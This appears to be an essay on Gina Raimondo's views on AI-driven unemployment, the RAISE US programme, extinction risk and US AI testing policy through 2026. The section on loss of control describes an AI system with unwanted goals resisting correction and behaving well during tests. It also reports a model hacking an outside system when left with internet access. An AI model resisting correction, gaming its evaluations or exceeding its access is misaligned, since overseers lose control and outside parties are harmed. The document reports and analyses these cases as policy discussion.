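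For comparison, the Boston Consulting Group estimated in April 2026 that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs over five years (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). If AI eliminated all 25 million and nothing else changed, unemployment would reach 10% if about two-fifths of the people who lost those jobs were out of work at the same time, and 15% if three-quarters were. Unemployment of 10% is imaginable if the losses come quickly, but 15% would require new work to appear very slowly or hardly at all.

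In March 2026 Raimondo made the warning in a *New York Times* essay headlined "America Cannot Withstand the Economic Shock That's Coming", as reproduced in a mailing-list post, Sawyer (2026), in *Gina Raimondo*. The essay is more careful than its headline. Raimondo calls mass unemployment caused by AI "a potential crisis on the horizon" and refuses to accept that it has to happen. If nobody finds solutions, she writes, "anxiety will turn into rage, and political backlash will follow." Job loss is therefore also a problem of trust, since voters who blame AI for their unemployment are unlikely to care how well it was tested.

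### RAISE US

On 25 June 2026 Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US to help workers through the change. It started with more than $500 million and agreements with four states (Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah). It will test incentives for companies to retrain and redeploy their own staff, new kinds of support for people between jobs, and new kinds of training. It plans to judge the results by whether people find good jobs and keep them, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

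In the launch announcement, she said that "we shouldn't fearmonger" and that she believed AI would "create new jobs and industries over time", though the transition could be disruptive. This was a milder view than the one she gave in San Francisco, where she had contrasted AI with technologies that eventually gave people new work. But she was no milder about the consequences, telling Boak that unemployment could reach a level that "could destabilize our country and our democracy".

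Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the project's partners, so some of the companies that sell automation are helping to fund work on its side effects. They may be taking responsibility, or they may see this as a cheap way to prevent taxes and regulation. The advisory board also includes the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American labour federation, and several leading labour economists, who would presumably object if the project were only for show.

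Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, doubt that programmes of this sort work. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (2026), they argue that government safety nets for displaced workers have failed before and could leave millions idle. They are criticising large federal spending, whereas RAISE US is a private organisation running trials in a few states. But Raimondo told Boak she hopes Congress will eventually copy whatever succeeds, and their objection will apply if it does. Measuring whether people keep their new jobs is a reasonable response, provided RAISE US also publishes the failures.

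By the time Raimondo spoke at Harvard on 18 November, the organisation had raised "three quarters of a billion dollars", The Harvard Crimson reports. Some of it will help pay for a year of service for entry-level workers in Maryland, in jobs such as health care and literacy coaching. If unemployment reached 10%, the full sum would come to about $75 for each additional person out of work. Only the federal government could pay for a response to unemployment on that scale, and Raimondo said she had "almost no confidence" that it would do anything before a massive crisis.

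### Does low unemployment hide the effect?

The official unemployment rate showed no sign of such a crisis. It was 4.0% in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026), which summarises the government's release of 4 December. It had been 4.3% in March, the month of her essay.

Someone at Harvard had already asked how this fitted with her warnings. Holcomb replied that "one report doesn't make a full story" and that the statistics mask AI's effect on the workforce.

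He is right that the unemployment rate can mislead. It counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it falls when the jobless stop looking. This happened in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs but the rate edged down because about 178,000 people left the labour force, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the previous year.

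But that cannot hide much, because adding the whole million back as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 4.6%. AI is also not the obvious reason for the shrinkage. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that net immigration was close to zero, so by most estimates the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. Rainey reports that another economist, Carl Weinberg, told clients that the economy was at or near full employment and that employers were running out of people to hire.

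A national average could still hide serious harm to a small group. Fortune (2026) cites a Stanford study that found a 16% drop in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also cites the Budget Lab at Yale, which checks the labour market every month and had found that its measures of AI's impact were flat or following existing trends. Both could be right, since young people in a few occupations are a tiny part of the workforce. Raimondo told her Harvard audience that entry-level jobs might suffer most. The official unemployment rate could miss some of that harm, because a 22-year-old who stops looking for work and goes back to college no longer counts as unemployed.

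## Extinction and loss of control: Raimondo, safety advocates and sceptics

Raimondo doesn't seem to have ever given a figure for the chance that AI ends humanity, though she gave one for the unemployment it might cause. Her two clearest remarks on extinction, in February and November 2024, appear to conflict. She also made several vaguer remarks about AI systems that do things nobody intended.

### From "longer-term AI risks" to "our own undoing"

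In their July 2023 article, Blinken and Raimondo described the safety commitments that AI companies had just made to the White House as a starting point for limiting "near-term risks". They promised to work with other governments on "longer-term AI risks", starting with understanding them, but didn't say what these risks were. Many readers would have thought of extinction, because two months earlier the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had joined hundreds of researchers and executives in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the phrase also fits slower changes, such as job losses.

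At Bletchley Park that November, Raimondo said the most advanced AI systems were dangerous partly because they "may not operate as we intend". The phrase covers both ordinary faults and loss of control, and she gave no example to show which worried her.

In February 2024 Raimondo told reporters that people frequently asked her whether AI would "eliminate the human race". Barr reports that she pushed back on the idea, saying that these were the "early innings" and that "we are in charge of how we develop and use and regulate AI". A safety advocate could agree with all of that and still fear that people might lose control of much more capable models later. Raimondo gave no reason to think that people would stay in control of those models.

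That May, she told NPR that models could do things "that the developers didn't even think they were capable of". Her example was hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true, though her wording sounds closer to loss of control. She thought testing would let the government "be sure" that models did what their developers intended.

Raimondo finally brought up extinction in a major speech in San Francisco in November 2024. According to her prepared text, she said some experts worried that AI could "go off the rails and lead to our extinction". A few lines later she warned against letting ambition "allow us to sleepwalk into our own undoing". By "undoing" she may have meant extinction, or she may have meant AI replacing people, mass unemployment or threats to global security, which she mentioned in the sentences just before.

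Raimondo seems to have changed her line about extinction on stage. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) quotes her as warning of "the possibility of human extinction", a phrase not in her prepared text. The group doesn't say whether she still attributed the fear to experts. Even if she didn't, calling extinction possible is a much weaker claim than calling it likely.

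### A changed view or a changed audience?

Raimondo may have become more worried between February and November. TIME, which interviewed her in May 2024, described her as startled by the pace of AI over the previous year. By November her Institute had also tested a frontier model, so she had better information than before.

Her audience had changed too. In February she was answering reporters in an election year and had good reason to be reassuring. In November, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency, she was addressing safety scientists and AI companies. The Institute's future was in doubt, and if she wanted it to survive, she had a reason to dwell on the dangers it worked on.

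The change of audience probably explains more, because her main point was the same as in February, though her tone was more anxious. She told the San Francisco meeting that "we have a choice", since people were developing the technology and would decide what it became.

Her 2026 remarks also suggest that she hadn't become convinced AI might kill everyone. Extinction was a much more prominent subject by then, but at Harvard she talked about other dangers. She said that if all AI did was put everyone out of work and cause "untold amounts of biosecurity problems and cyber problems", "we would be crazy to allow it to happen" (The Harvard Crimson). She was there to discuss jobs, so her not mentioning extinction is only weak evidence.

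She does not endorse the extinction claim as her own view or say how probable extinction is in any of these texts. She came closest in San Francisco, with the phrase about possibility.

### Why safety advocates fear losing control

TIME reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on AI, is among the experts who fear that humanity may be unable to control artificial general intelligence. This would be a system at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

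Developers train a model instead of writing its rules line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it will try to do. If training gave a very capable system a goal that its developers didn't want, the system would have a reason to stop them from correcting it, and it might behave well during the tests. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but humanity might not get a second attempt after losing control of such a system. Safety advocates therefore think governments should act before anyone has proof that the danger is real.

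Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke on a panel at the same San Francisco meeting as Raimondo. He named loss of control as a serious concern, alongside bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and said "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory". He pointed out that nobody could verify that AI companies were following their published plans for handling more dangerous models. He added that governments would have to be careful about how they required testing.

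The Center for AI Policy quoted Amodei with approval and praised Raimondo for recognising that the dangers were too great for "blind trust in America's AI companies". This gives her more credit than her speech supports, because she had praised the industry for "leading the way on safety" and had not asked for mandatory tests.

By 2026, some people at AI companies were far more specific. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and warned that people building advanced AI believe it could do this by 2030. Daniel Castro reports both statements, and disagrees with them, in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, a Center for Data Innovation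 article.

### The sceptics' case

Castro argues that Hubinger's number has no empirical basis, because no AI system has ever set out to exterminate people and there is no record from which to calculate how often that happens. He also says that extinction would require an AI system to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and get enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People would then have to fail to notice or contain it, and it would have to overcome every remaining obstacle. He concedes that researchers have seen parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but says there is little evidence that the whole sequence will occur.

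Breaking the scenario into steps is helpful, but it doesn't show that the total probability is tiny. Suppose each of the five steps has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then about 3%, which would still be alarming. If each step has a 63% chance, the total is about 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. These numbers are only illustrations, but people with fairly similar views about each step can end up far apart on extinction.

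Castro's better argument is that capability and safety can improve together. A more capable model might be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints, and researchers could use it to find flaws in other models. If so, holding AI back would also hold back some of the tools for controlling it. Safety advocates could reply that a model able to find every flaw could also exploit those flaws, so safety would depend heavily on whether it had the right goals.

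Castro also thinks some extinction scenarios assume more mature technology than exists. He writes that self-driving cars still work only under carefully defined conditions and that household robots remain limited. He grants that these limits don't make superintelligence impossible or even distant.

Raimondo made a related point in June 2026, when she said in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026) that AI would probably deliver the promised productivity, but that companies would take longer to "rewire themselves" than some people in Silicon Valley expected. She was talking about jobs, however, and slow adoption is less reassuring about loss of control, because a dangerous model could escape from the company that built it before anyone else had adopted it.

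The sceptics who took power in January 2025 were more concerned that safety policy would slow innovation. Euronews' *AI experts and officials gather to discuss safety amid Trump administration uncertainty* (2024) reports that Trump's campaign had promised to repeal Biden's executive order because it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", though he hadn't made clear which parts he disliked. In San Francisco, Raimondo answered that the Institute was "not in the business of stifling innovation" and that dangerous AI was in neither party's interest.

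Vice President JD Vance made the new administration's case to world leaders in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, in *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). That conference was the Bletchley summit, where Raimondo had announced her Institute. He told the audience that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025).

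Vance has a point that safety rules can do harm. If AI speeds up the discovery of a cancer drug, as Raimondo also hoped, then delaying AI means more people die of cancer. But that harm has little bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Vance didn't deny that AI could be dangerous, and *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) says he conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

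### The Institute loses the word "safety"

Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, renamed her Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Describing the Institute without naming Raimondo, he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had long used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

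This is a strange description of an agency that couldn't regulate anyone. In the same statement, Lutnick promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards", and Carvao (2025) called his language "somewhat contradictory". A week earlier, Lutnick had said at an awards ceremony, much as Raimondo could have, that companies want somewhere to go to find out whether a model is safe, and that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

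Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that the administration planned to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name, and that a draft announcement left its duties largely unchanged. After the final announcement dropped the word, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for an advocacy group that the core mission was continuing under a new name. But Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

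Both are partly right. Lutnick kept voluntary testing and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are the kinds of misuse that Raimondo's Institute mostly tested for. His examples leave out loss of control, and a focus on "demonstrable" risks puts it at a disadvantage because safety advocates want to prevent it before anyone can demonstrate it.

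The administration then renamed the centre again. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The administration, which had dismissed fears of superintelligence as overblown, now applies the word even to ordinary chatbots.

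The centre's independence has weakened too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. The administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

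### Should governments act on loss of control now?

Raimondo put most of her effort into more immediate dangers, though she never said that governments should wait to address longer-term ones. In 2023 she and Blinken planned to act on near-term risks and study longer-term ones. Her Institute's tests followed roughly the same order.

Events in July 2026 made the longer-term problem look less remote. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built to work for long periods had failed in new ways during internal use. The company paused access because its existing pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. Raimondo had told NPR that such tests would let the government be sure of how models behave. OpenAI's experience suggests that the tests can't provide that certainty, at least for models that work on a problem for much longer than a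 normal test lasts.

In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. An outside testing company had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. The article also reports that OpenAI had halted some internal work on a new model because the model might pose a cyber threat.

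These incidents are good evidence that containment already needs work. They don't show that extinction is likely, and they don't amount to loss of control in the strict sense, because the developers could still stop the models. Castro agrees that companies and governments should improve containment. The remaining dispute is whether governments should also restrict development until containment is better.

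### Who would enforce her release rule?

In San Francisco, Raimondo proposed two rules that are easy to confuse. She said developers must not release models that will endanger people, which seems to mean that someone has to show a model is dangerous before it is held back. She also said a system "shouldn't be released" if governments can't certify it as safe. The second rule is far stricter, because developers would have to hold back an untested model even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

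Later in the same speech, she called the Institute "not a regulator" and said its work would help the industry avoid "overly burdensome regulation". She didn't say who would stop a company that released an uncertified model. She had told NPR in May that penalties would need an act of Congress, so her position was consistent if she meant the strict rule as a hope about what Congress would do later. It was not American policy in 2024. A sceptic could add that no existing test can certify a frontier model as safe, so the rule would ban all of them.

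Amodei was clearer than Raimondo on this point, though he ran one of the companies that would have to comply. He was still asking for more regulation a year later. In a television interview in November 2025, he said company heads should make fewer of the decisions about AI's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

Raimondo has since moved closer to binding tests. She told Masters of Scale in June 2026 that models need testing by the federal government "before they're released into the world." She said she had done this as secretary, but that overstates her record, since companies took part voluntarily. In April, she had told a podcast that the US shouldn't follow Europe on regulation because Europe "has no great AI companies" (Axios). She seems to want a narrow federal testing law without the rest of the European approach.

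However, European law already applies to American companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has kept releasing models, so binding rules haven't killed the industry as Vance feared they might. The framework is weaker evidence that the rules work, because a company can write a good framework and still build an unsafe model.

The American arrangements remain voluntary and are hard for outsiders to examine. The White House finalised a testing framework in August 2026 but didn't publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In late September, Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with the leading companies (TechSpot's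 *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). Amodei's complaint that nobody can check whether companies keep their promises still applies, and it is now also hard to check what the government asks of them.

Raimondo's solution depends on Congress, which she said at Harvard rarely does anything important before a "full-blown crisis". She was talking about jobs, but if the same is true of AI safety, Congress won't pass a testing law until after the kind of accident the law is meant to prevent.

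### How fast is too fast?

"This isn't about slowing innovation," Raimondo said in San Francisco. Later in the speech, she asked for AI to develop "at a pace that allows us to adjust", and she ended by asking developers to work "at a pace that works for all humanity". Those requests would mean slowing innovation unless society can adjust as fast as companies invent. She may have meant that companies could invent as fast as they liked but should be more careful about what they released, though the speech doesn't make this clear.

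By June 2026 she had become dismissive of a slowdown. "Slowing down AI, I don't even know what that means, truthfully," she told Masters of Scale, and asked how anyone could do it globally. In April she had said "the problem isn't AI" and blamed the lack of a plan for workers.

By September, the heads of some of the largest AI companies were more cautious in public about the pace of AI than Raimondo. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for ways to slow AI if that became necessary (Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Trump rejected the idea two days later, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He and his allies considered the executives'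 fears exaggerated or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, partly answers her June question. It disclosed that the company had paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, stayed on hold for longer. Slowing AI can therefore be as simple as a company not starting its next training run.

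Her point about doing it globally is harder to answer, because OpenAI's pause did not bind its competitors in China or at home. The pause was also much too short to help with her main worry, jobs. Two weeks may be enough to strengthen the safeguards around a training system, but a call-centre worker, one of the people Raimondo says deserve another chapter of work, would need far longer to train for a new job.
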